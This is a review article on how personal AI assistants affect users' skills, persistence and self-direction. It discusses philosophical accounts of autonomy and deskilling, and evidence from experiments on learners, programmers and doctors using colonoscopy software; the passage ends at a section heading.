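# How personal AI assistants affect users' skills, judgement and self-direction

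## What it means for an assistant to support or weaken self-direction

A personal AI assistant is a conversational AI system that one person uses repeatedly for tasks, advice or decisions, often with a memory of past conversations. People ask assistants to fix a spreadsheet, word a difficult email, explain a diagnosis or weigh up a job offer. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask how regular use affects people's ability to act for themselves: whether they keep their skills, still make their own judgements and stay in charge of where their lives are heading.

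Until recently, assistants mostly responded only when asked. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced always-on agents that work on their own, within permissions and approvals that the user controls. By December, ordinary paying subscribers could have one. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's own examples of what a dot can do: spot an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, watch for apartments that fit the user's budget, or find that a recently bought television has dropped in price and start a refund request once the user approves. Assistants also store information about their users. Gemini now lets people see and edit what it has stored about them, and Campbell (2026) points out in *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* that this is one way to shape its answers.

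Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, describe the change as one from fulfilling tasks to intercepting initiatives, meaning that the software predicts what a user would do next and does it first. They draw on a definition by Gabriel and colleagues (2024), under which an assistant plans and carries out actions for the user in line with the user's expectations, and in particular avoids surprising the user. This standard is modest, because an assistant could consistently meet it while its user drifted far from their original goals.

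Human ratings help to shape how assistants answer. After a language model has learned from a very large body of text, people compare its answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer uses those predictions to train the assistant further. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also use training text that models generate from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central part. Most of that feedback records what people liked at the time.

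### Competence and authenticity

Self-direction means setting one's own long-term goals and pursuing them, rather than following prompts and suggestions. It is part of autonomy, which means governing one's own life. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) splits autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to judge and act, which depends on capacities such as memory, imagination, planning, self-control and emotional regulation. Authenticity is acting on values that are one's own, free of distortion or illegitimate outside influence. Some philosophers think autonomy involves more than this, but the paper treats self-government as the core that rival accounts share.

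A person can have either part without the other. Someone may invest shrewdly but pursue wealth only because an app keeps praising them for it. Someone else may know what kind of parent they want to be but lack the self-control to become that parent.

Authenticity is the harder part to define. On older accounts, a choice is authentic if the person endorses the motives behind it when they decide. A hiring manager who cares about fairness but unknowingly uses a biased program to filter 250 applications fails this test, because her choice goes against values she still holds. Values change over a lifetime, often for good reasons, so Buijsman and colleagues also consider how they changed. They acknowledge that philosophers agree on little here, but propose that the person must, at a minimum, be able to become aware of the change, at least in principle. Otherwise the person can't judge whether the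 new value fits who they are. An assistant that changes a user's mind through open argument can meet this condition, but one that gradually shifts their views through wording they never notice may not.

People can lose autonomy in one domain and keep it in others, because competence depends largely on knowledge and practice specific to a kind of task. Buijsman and colleagues describe a coder who gradually loses some ability to write code alone. If the coder and the assistant together produce better code than the coder used to, the loss may be harmless, and relying on the assistant for the small task may even give the coder more control over larger goals. They worry much more about losses of autonomy in decision-making and values. A loss would also affect more domains if it weakened a skill that many of them share, such as metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and notice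 when it is going wrong.

The two parts differ in how easily people can repair them. Competence sometimes returns when a person stops using the system. A person whose values have shifted may not see that anything needs repair, and has to use those same values to judge whether it does.

### Offloading, deskilling, never-skilling and overreliance

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head to reduce the thinking a task requires, such as doing a long sum on paper. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher uses this example to make a point he takes from the psychologist Donald Norman. People do better arithmetic with paper because it changes the task. Instead of holding figures in memory, they write them down and apply a procedure. Offloading therefore leaves people with different thinking to do, and its effects depend on what that new thinking is. With a chatbot, it is often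 wording a request and checking the reply, though users do not always check.

Deskilling is losing a skill one had because a tool now does the work. Many adults who once did mental arithmetic easily now struggle with it after years of using a calculator. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training, as when a beginner has an assistant write the first draft of every program and never learns to write one. Buijsman and colleagues treat this failure to learn as a form of deskilling, but it has to be measured differently. Researchers can compare a deskilled worker with that worker's own past performance, whereas for a learner who never had the skill they need a comparison group who trained without the tool.

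Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when one should have checked or rejected it. For example, a tenant over-relies by sending the landlord a letter that cites a rule the assistant got wrong, without looking the rule up. Even an expert who has lost no skill can do this on the first day of use. Buijsman and colleagues trace overreliance to a lack of warning signs. A broken shovel looks broken, and radiologists learn how MRI scans go wrong, such as when a patient fails to hold their breath. AI systems seldom give such signs, so users often lack a prompt to question the output. Some users then trust too little, which also harms them. Deskilling makes overreliance worse, because people who have lost the skill, or only their confidence in it, are less likely to overrule a bad suggestion.

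### Danaher's replies to three objections

Danaher wrote in 2018, when the obvious examples of assistants were Siri, Cortana and Google Assistant. He considered three objections, from most general to most specific, and concluded that none is decisive but each holds in some circumstances.

The most general objection is that assistants cause the mind to degenerate. Danaher takes it from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage* (2014), which disputes a claim made by the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead in 1911. Whitehead held that civilisation advances as people learn to do more things without thinking about them, because hard thought is scarce and should be saved for decisive moments. Carr replies that relying on automation weakens the capacity for hard thought that Whitehead wanted to save. He cites research on the generation effect, in which people remember and understand material better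 when they have had to work for it. In one experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues (2006), people solved a river-crossing puzzle on a computer, some with on-screen prompts showing which moves were allowed and some without. The prompted group was faster at first, but the unprompted group eventually solved the puzzle more efficiently, with fewer wrong moves, and remembered better how to do it eight months later.

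Danaher grants that people probably do get worse at what they stop doing, but he replies that Carr must also show that the decline either spreads well beyond the task or affects an ability so valuable in itself that life is much worse without it. His counterexample is his bank's budgeting software, which sorts his spending and suggests savings. He no longer tries to keep track in his head, and he saves more each month. The example suits his argument conveniently, since by his own account he had tried to budget several times and failed, so he had little skill to lose. His other argument is stronger. Research on scarcity suggests that people short of money or time spend so much attention on the shortage that they think less well about everything else. An assistant that takes over part of the load could free some of that attention.

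For Danaher, the harm in offloading a task depends on why the task is worth doing. If its value lies in the result and the person is unlikely to lose access to the tool, offloading it does little harm. If the value lies in doing the task, or the person could realistically lose access, they should keep practising the skill.

The second objection concerns autonomy. Assistants can cut the link between what people choose and what happens. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can take little credit for a clean floor. Danaher thinks this is acceptable in many cases. He takes more seriously the worry that assistants arrange the options people choose from. The complexity scientist David Krakauer compares users of recommendation software to the lotus eaters in the *Odyssey*, sailors who ate a sweet fruit and stopped wanting to go home. The comparison suits self-direction because the sailors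 lost their goal but not their ability to row.

To test the worry, Danaher borrows three conditions for autonomous choice from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The person needs reasons they can understand, an adequate range of good options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Danaher thinks a person who chooses among several recommendations still reflects on their reasons, and that even deferring to a single recommendation can be a reasoned decision, at least until the deference becomes automatic. A good filter helps with the second condition when someone faces too many options. The third condition troubles him most. A nudge arranges choices to make one option more likely to be picked, and the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudging" for software that keeps rearranging the choices based on a person's past behaviour. Danaher answers that nobody's preferences were ever entirely their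 own, that churches and states shaped them for centuries, and that users can refuse the tool. He accepts that some of the risk requires regulation.

Danaher trusts people to tell whether a choice has made them happy and to stop using a tool that serves them badly. The argument of Buijsman and colleagues undermines that safeguard, because people whose values have shifted without their noticing will judge the results by their new values. How well the safeguard works depends on how often assistants change people's values and how often people notice, so judging it takes evidence as well as philosophical argument.

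The third objection is about relationships. The philosopher Evan Selinger criticised apps that sent affectionate texts to a partner on a schedule, calling them deceptive. Danaher disagrees, because a person can write sincere messages on Monday and have software send them through the week. Selinger also argues that some messages matter because the sender was thinking of the other person at that moment. Danaher finds this close to an objection in principle, but thinks it applies only to some messages. "I love you" often depends on the sender's thought in a way that a text about arriving safely does not, since that text is useful for its information whoever or whatever sends it. He therefore thinks people should keep writing messages like "I love you" themselves at least some of the time. He also observes that people say "I love you" back without thinking, so critics who object only to the software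 need to explain why it is worse.

### When losing a skill matters

Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill reduces a person's autonomy only when the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, knowing what one values, or acting on those values. For example, they do not count it as a loss of empowerment when a navigator who uses satellite navigation (GPS) forgets how to find a ship's position by the stars, because the navigator still knows where the ship is, chooses the port and gets there.

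The answer can change with circumstances, even for navigation. In 2016 The Christian Science Monitor's *Finding a place the 19th-century way* reported that cadets at the US Naval Academy again had to learn to steer by the stars. *The Navy's star lesson* (2025) says the reason is resilience, since a boater who knows only GPS is lost when the system fails. This is Danaher's point about losing access to the tool, so the test needs to estimate how dependable the tool is.

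Inuit hunters are a harder case. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) cites work by Aporta and Higgs (2005) on the risks these hunters face if they lose their wayfinding skill. Their communities had already taken up rifles and snowmobiles, but elders saw GPS differently. An essay on the site of NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, explains that a hunter on a snowmobile still had to understand the land, while one with GPS could travel successfully knowing very little about it. Finding the way and reading the environment were one skill for the hunter, so losing it fails the first part of the test. City drivers lose something similar on a smaller scale. USC Dornsife's *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating* links handheld navigation devices to poorer wayfinding and less awareness of one's surroundings.

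A skill can also matter because it supports another one. Buijsman and colleagues think programmers will still need to learn coding when machines write most code, because learning it helps them understand programs well enough to diagnose the machine's errors. They are less concerned about mental arithmetic once a person has a feel for numbers, because calculators are far more reliable than AI systems and a calculator's serious errors are easier to spot.

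The test gives different results for different tasks. Formatting a list of references passes easily, but having an assistant read a contract can affect how accurately a user sees their own situation. Writing tasks vary. It matters little who words a complaint to an airline, but a person who drafts a letter to an estranged brother may discover what they want to say to him by writing it. An assistant can also cause harm without any loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues stress that someone can remain perfectly able to write their own public comment on a planning proposal and still submit an assistant's version that misstates their position.

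Studies of assistants have to measure what people can do alone, how they judge, and what they value. To measure skill, researchers can test how well a person does the task once the assistant is gone. To measure judgement, they need to check whether people catch wrong answers as well as whether they accept right ones. Values are the hardest to measure, because a change of mind may be growth or distortion, and telling which it is takes some evidence of whether the person noticed the change and would stand by it. A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others. For example, a programmer may write excellent code unaided and still let an assistant decide whether they should leave their marriage.

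## What happens to practice and persistence when the assistant gives the answer

To learn what people can do after using an assistant, researchers usually run an experiment in two stages. They randomly assign people to work through practice problems with the assistant or to a control group that does the same problems without it. Then both groups take the same test alone. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if one does clearly worse on the test, the likely cause is how they practised.

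Only the test measures unassisted performance, because scores during practice combine the person's work with the assistant's. Practice normally makes people better, so someone who spends ten minutes copying answers to fraction problems may score below a control group that spent those minutes calculating, even if their own skill hasn't changed. This gap is closer to never-skilling (failing to gain a skill) than to deskilling (losing one).

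### Fractions and reading with an assistant in the sidebar

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a similar design, involving 1,222 people in the United States recruited through an online research platform. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group knew that some problems would come without help, but not which ones.

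Both groups had already seen one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, during practice. Participants saw the correct solution whenever they got an answer wrong. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

The table gives the average share of the three test problems that each group solved and skipped. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

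| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Effect size | Skipped: AI group / control | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | −0.45 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | −0.20 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | −0.42 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.42 |

The first experiment has a selection problem. To leave out people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and a simple attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group lost many of its weakest members while the AI group kept most of its own, which would have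 produced a gap on the test even if the assistant had no effect.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped anyone who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This time they lost similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and removed it before the test so that both groups saw something disappear from the screen.

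With these changes, the gap in solve rates fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large (p = 0.019), but the 95% confidence interval for the effect size runs from −0.36 to −0.03, so the true effect could be fairly substantial or close to nothing. Liu and colleagues also found a gap among people who had solved all three easy problems, with the AI group solving 0.78 of the test and the control group 0.85. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.24). The better experiment on fractions therefore supports the claim about performance but doesn't settle the one about persistence.

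The third experiment used practice questions for the SAT, the American university admissions test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how the writer of one would answer the other. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because that was too little time to read the texts. The AI group solved fewer questions and skipped more, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Both remained when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. The evidence for a loss of persistence comes mostly from this experiment, the smallest of the three.

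Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability, but the two are hard to separate, because someone who cannot remember how to divide fractions has more reason to skip. Skipped problems also count as unsolved, so extra skipping makes up about half of the gap in solving in both fraction experiments. In the second and third experiments, the groups also read different instructions, which encouraged the control group to take their time and the AI group to use the assistant. Some of the control group's extra effort on the test may have come from the advice to take their time.

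### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they mainly got answers from it, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the control group. They also skipped the most problems, 13%, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints.

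This pattern fits the idea that the harm comes from answers rather than hints, but it doesn't prove this, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Practice can hardly explain that difference, since both groups practised unaided. More likely, people who turn down help are better at fractions or more determined, and people who ask straight away for the answer may be less so. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between these groups on the pretest, but its three one-step problems were too few and too easy to rule out such differences.

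People who asked for answers also scored 0.11 lower on the test than on their own pretest, while the control group's score barely changed. The test problems were harder than the pretest problems, so the drop does not show that people forgot anything, and the control group may have needed its practice just to keep the same score.

To separate the effects of answers and hints properly, researchers have to decide who gets which. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up in detail. Over one semester, about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each. In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem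 closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try that Liu's participants lacked.

Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4, an older model. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The teachers gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

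During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% over the textbook classes, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. Students then took the exam without either assistant. Those who had used GPT Base scored 17% below the textbook classes, or about 5 points out of 100, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the textbook classes.

The two tutors differed in their willingness to give answers, and only GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, so its users might have learned wrong methods. But the researchers found no evidence that students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem. They also found that GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice grades about as much as its reasoning errors, though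 students should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. Both results suggest that students were copying without reading closely, which fits the chat records, where the most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. Liu's assistant had the right solution every time and its users still fell behind, so wrong answers cannot be the whole explanation.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identify six experiments, including Bastani's, in which researchers randomly chose which learners to steer towards a different use of the same tool. The methods include prompts that withhold answers, written guidance and compulsory note-taking. Four of the six raised later test scores. In the fifth, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance led students to paste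 in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports another positive result for a tool that teachers had shaped. Together, these studies provide stronger causal evidence against handing learners the answer than Liu's comparison does alone, although some ways of discouraging the habit fail.

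Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, instead varied the penalty for requesting help. They analysed results from 124 adults with university degrees, who solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each puzzle involved arranging six objects in the only order that satisfied five rules. A simulated assistant revealed the correct place of one object per request. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved. One group lost 0.1 of a point per request, another lost 0.18, and a third had no assistant.

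On the final puzzles, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group with cheap help took about 112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for the group that had practised alone. Wu and colleagues measured speed and accuracy together as the number of objects placed correctly per minute. That number rose by 1.95 for people who had no help, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with help slowing learning, but the difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test. At most, the randomised part of the study shows that people who could get cheap help gained speed more slowly.

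Wu and colleagues then asked which behaviour went with improvement. They estimated each person's skill before and after from speed and accuracy, and modelled the change like this:

change in skill = a + b × starting skill + c × solo share + individual variation

Solo share is the average fraction of the time on each puzzle that a person worked before first asking for help. The coefficient on starting skill was −0.53, meaning that people who started out weaker improved more. The coefficient on solo share was 0.125, so people who waited longer to ask for help also improved more. One extra minute of solo work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers on the final puzzles. The number of requests for help had no predictive value after controlling for starting skill.

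This result suggests that it matters when a person asks for help, as well as whether they ask. But the plausible range for c, 0.002 to 0.246, barely excludes zero. Participants also again chose their own behaviour, and someone who enjoys logic puzzles will probably both wait longer before asking and learn more.

### Why people might give up sooner

Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms that could reduce persistence. The first is a change in how long people expect work to take. After an assistant has produced a dozen answers in seconds, a calculation that takes two minutes by hand feels slow and tiring, although it is no harder than before. The researchers compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to better circumstances and stop noticing the benefit. The change would also reinforce itself, because each task a person hands over makes the next one feel harder to do alone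 and so more tempting to hand over.

The other mechanism is a loss of metacognition, specifically of people's knowledge of what they can do. People gain this knowledge by getting stuck on problems and sometimes solving them, and the experience helps them judge whether further effort will succeed. A person who has always been given the answer lacks that evidence and may abandon a problem they could have solved.

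Liu and colleagues did not measure either process. They could test the first by asking people, before and after using the assistant, how long a problem should take, and the second by asking people to predict their scores before the test. Other studies have asked people to judge their own learning, with mixed results. In the Turkish school, students who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not believe they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised American undergraduates' test scores but not their own ratings of how much they knew.

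There is evidence that people misjudge what they have learned with AI, but the Turkish students were overconfident, which should, if anything, make them keep trying for longer. The mechanism would explain skipping only if people underestimated themselves, or lost confidence sharply at the first problem they had to solve alone.

Wu and colleagues predicted people's final performance from how they had done while help was available. The predictions were too high for those who had asked for help and too low for those who had not. A person who judges their own ability by work they did with an assistant could make the same mistake.

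The skipping may also have simpler explanations. The AI group had practised less, so the test problems were harder for them. They may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues took a sidebar away from the control group too, but losing examples they had already seen is a much smaller loss than losing an assistant that solves every problem. Testing people on an unrelated task would help to separate these explanations. If people who had used an assistant for fractions also gave up sooner on anagrams, missed practice in fractions could not be the reason.

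### Study time and what people remember later

People usually decide for themselves how long to work on a problem, and they can use an assistant to finish sooner. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, studied 120 business students at a Brazilian university who had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT and half could not use any AI. Forty-five days later, he gave them a surprise test of 20 questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, an effect size of 0.68. The ChatGPT group also reported preparing for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65, which suggests that shorter study explains part of it.

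Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, but he did not test the students just after they had prepared. For his forgetting curves, he assumed that both groups started at 100%. The students who used ChatGPT may instead have learned less initially and forgotten at the same rate as the other group.

The trial has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the control group had avoided AI. Each student presented one topic, but the test covered all of them, so much of it was on material they had not prepared. The statistics on study time are also inconsistent. Barcaui reports a t value of 4.92 for the difference in hours, but his averages and spreads imply about 11. His finding agrees with the Turkish experiment, but it is weaker evidence.

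Contractor and Reyes kept study time nearly equal and found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI. Both groups used almost all the time. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, though that gap could be chance (p = 0.068).

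Some of the first gain may be due to cheating, since students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the test. Without the students who admitted cheating, the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations. But nobody broke the rules in the second session, and the AI group's unaided essays that week also got somewhat higher marks.

How the students used the tool explains part of this. Contractor and Reyes found from the chat logs that 61% of those who used AI only worked alongside it, mostly by asking it to explain things. Another 9%, probably fewer than ten people, only had it do the work for them. In the first session, this smaller group's essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. These students also chose how to use the tool, so the comparison has the same weakness as Liu's, but it shows how good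 assisted work can hide that someone has learned little.

The tasks also differed. Liu's participants already knew how to add fractions and mainly needed practice, whereas the Middlebury students knew almost nothing about their subject, and an assistant that explains a new idea gives a beginner something to learn from. The time students spend probably matters too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which AI use harmed exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as their classmates scored just as well in the exam.

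Studies of AI and learning do not usually find harm. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those studies tested tools adapted for teaching, though, so the average is weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant affects someone who uses it to get through their homework.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, on 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from the essays they had just written. Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

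In a published comment, Stanković and colleagues criticise the study by Kosmyna and colleagues for its sample size, its EEG analysis and inconsistencies in how it reports results. Liu and colleagues also list it among the studies limited by small samples. Even a much larger version would be hard to interpret, because people who have less writing to do will presumably show less of the brain activity associated with writing, and that alone does not mean they will write worse later. Studies that test people afterwards give better evidence of whether they do.

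### What a short session cannot show

Liu's participants used the assistant for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether they would still have been behind the next morning. A lasting change in how someone approaches hard problems would matter much more than a brief loss of patience after losing a convenient tool, but the test results could reflect either.

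Liu and colleagues warn that these effects could build up unnoticed over months or years until they are difficult to reverse. They present this as a possibility, and their data can neither support it nor rule it out. Repeated use might wear down persistence a little each time, or people might adjust and learn when to ask for an answer and when to work something out. There is a hint of such adjustment in the Turkish school, where students sent GPT Tutor more messages over the four sessions and increasingly asked for help or tried out their own answers. However, GPT Tutor may have taught them to do this by refusing to give solutions, which an ordinary assistant would not do.

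Each of the longer studies answers only part of the question. The Turkish experiment ran for a semester, but students took every exam right after practising the same topic. Barcaui tested students after 45 days, and Contractor and Reyes after a week, but in both studies students had prepared only one topic.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platover the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It links generative AI to less time spent on problems and less knowledge gained from them. The analysis is observational and relies on differences in how easily problems can be handed to an AI and in whether students work under supervision. It is useful evidence that the pattern exists outside the laboratory, but other changes over those years could have contributed, and the comparison does not isolate the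 effect of repeated use on one person.

Measuring that directly would mean assigning people to use an assistant in different ways for months and testing them without it at intervals. Some of those tests should come after several weeks without the assistant, to show whether any loss goes away once people do the work themselves again.

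## Skill loss and skill gain over months of work

Workplaces come closer to such a test, because people there use AI for months and sometimes have to work without it. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining of the large bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and doctors who find more adenomas lower their patients' risk of dying from it. Some hospitals now use software that draws a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp. The software takes over part of a skilled task, although it is not a conversational assistant, and hospitals record what doctors find with and without it.

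### Finding polyps before and after AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced the software. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once the software was in use (odds ratio 0.69).

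The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so according to the review, a different mix of patients, the time of year or some other trend could explain the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, because the national registry records these without waiting for a laboratory to examine the tissue.

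| Doctors | What counts as a find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

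Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once the software is gone. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software's box may search less thoroughly on a day without it and soon get back into the habit of searching thoroughly. People who use an assistant daily are more like the Polish doctors, since they usually have the tool and only occasionally work without it.

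The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which overlaps with the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not detect a decline in finding the smallest ones. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. This group's last phase came an average of 17 months after its first, and doctors who are still learning might have been expected to improve in that time, so a flat result could mean that some learning did not happen.

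Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year studying how clinicians in radiation oncology at one hospital worked with AI that helped to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, summarise the result as an early gain in productivity followed by a gradual dulling of expert judgement, which Ehsan and colleagues call "intuition rust". The study used qualitative methods, which suit a change that is hard to count and that specialists might notice in themselves before it affects any patient. It does not estimate how much worse the specialists would plan a treatment alone, and specialists can feel rusty without performing any worse.

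### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had to learn something new for a task, as programmers often do at work. They all used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

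The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group, out of a possible 27 (effect size 0.74, p = 0.01). They were not significantly faster, with median times of about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The assistant did help people finish. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

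The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group learned. Buijsman and colleagues argue that programmers still need this skill to diagnose errors in AI-written code.

In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. These checks make their main result more trustworthy than one that relies on participants' word. The recordings also let them sort most of the AI group by how they used the assistant.

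| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
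| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, but scored 26 percentage points higher. Those who kept asking it to fix their code scored lowest and took the longest. But the groups are tiny, and the highest-scoring group had only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison has the same weakness as Liu's comparison of people who asked for answers with people who asked for hints.

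The whole session took about an hour, so it can't show a loss that builds up over months, but programmers' reports about their daily work are consistent with one. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, while getting better at designing software and directing AI agents, so some of them may be exchanging one skill for another.

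### Confidence and ownership after copying

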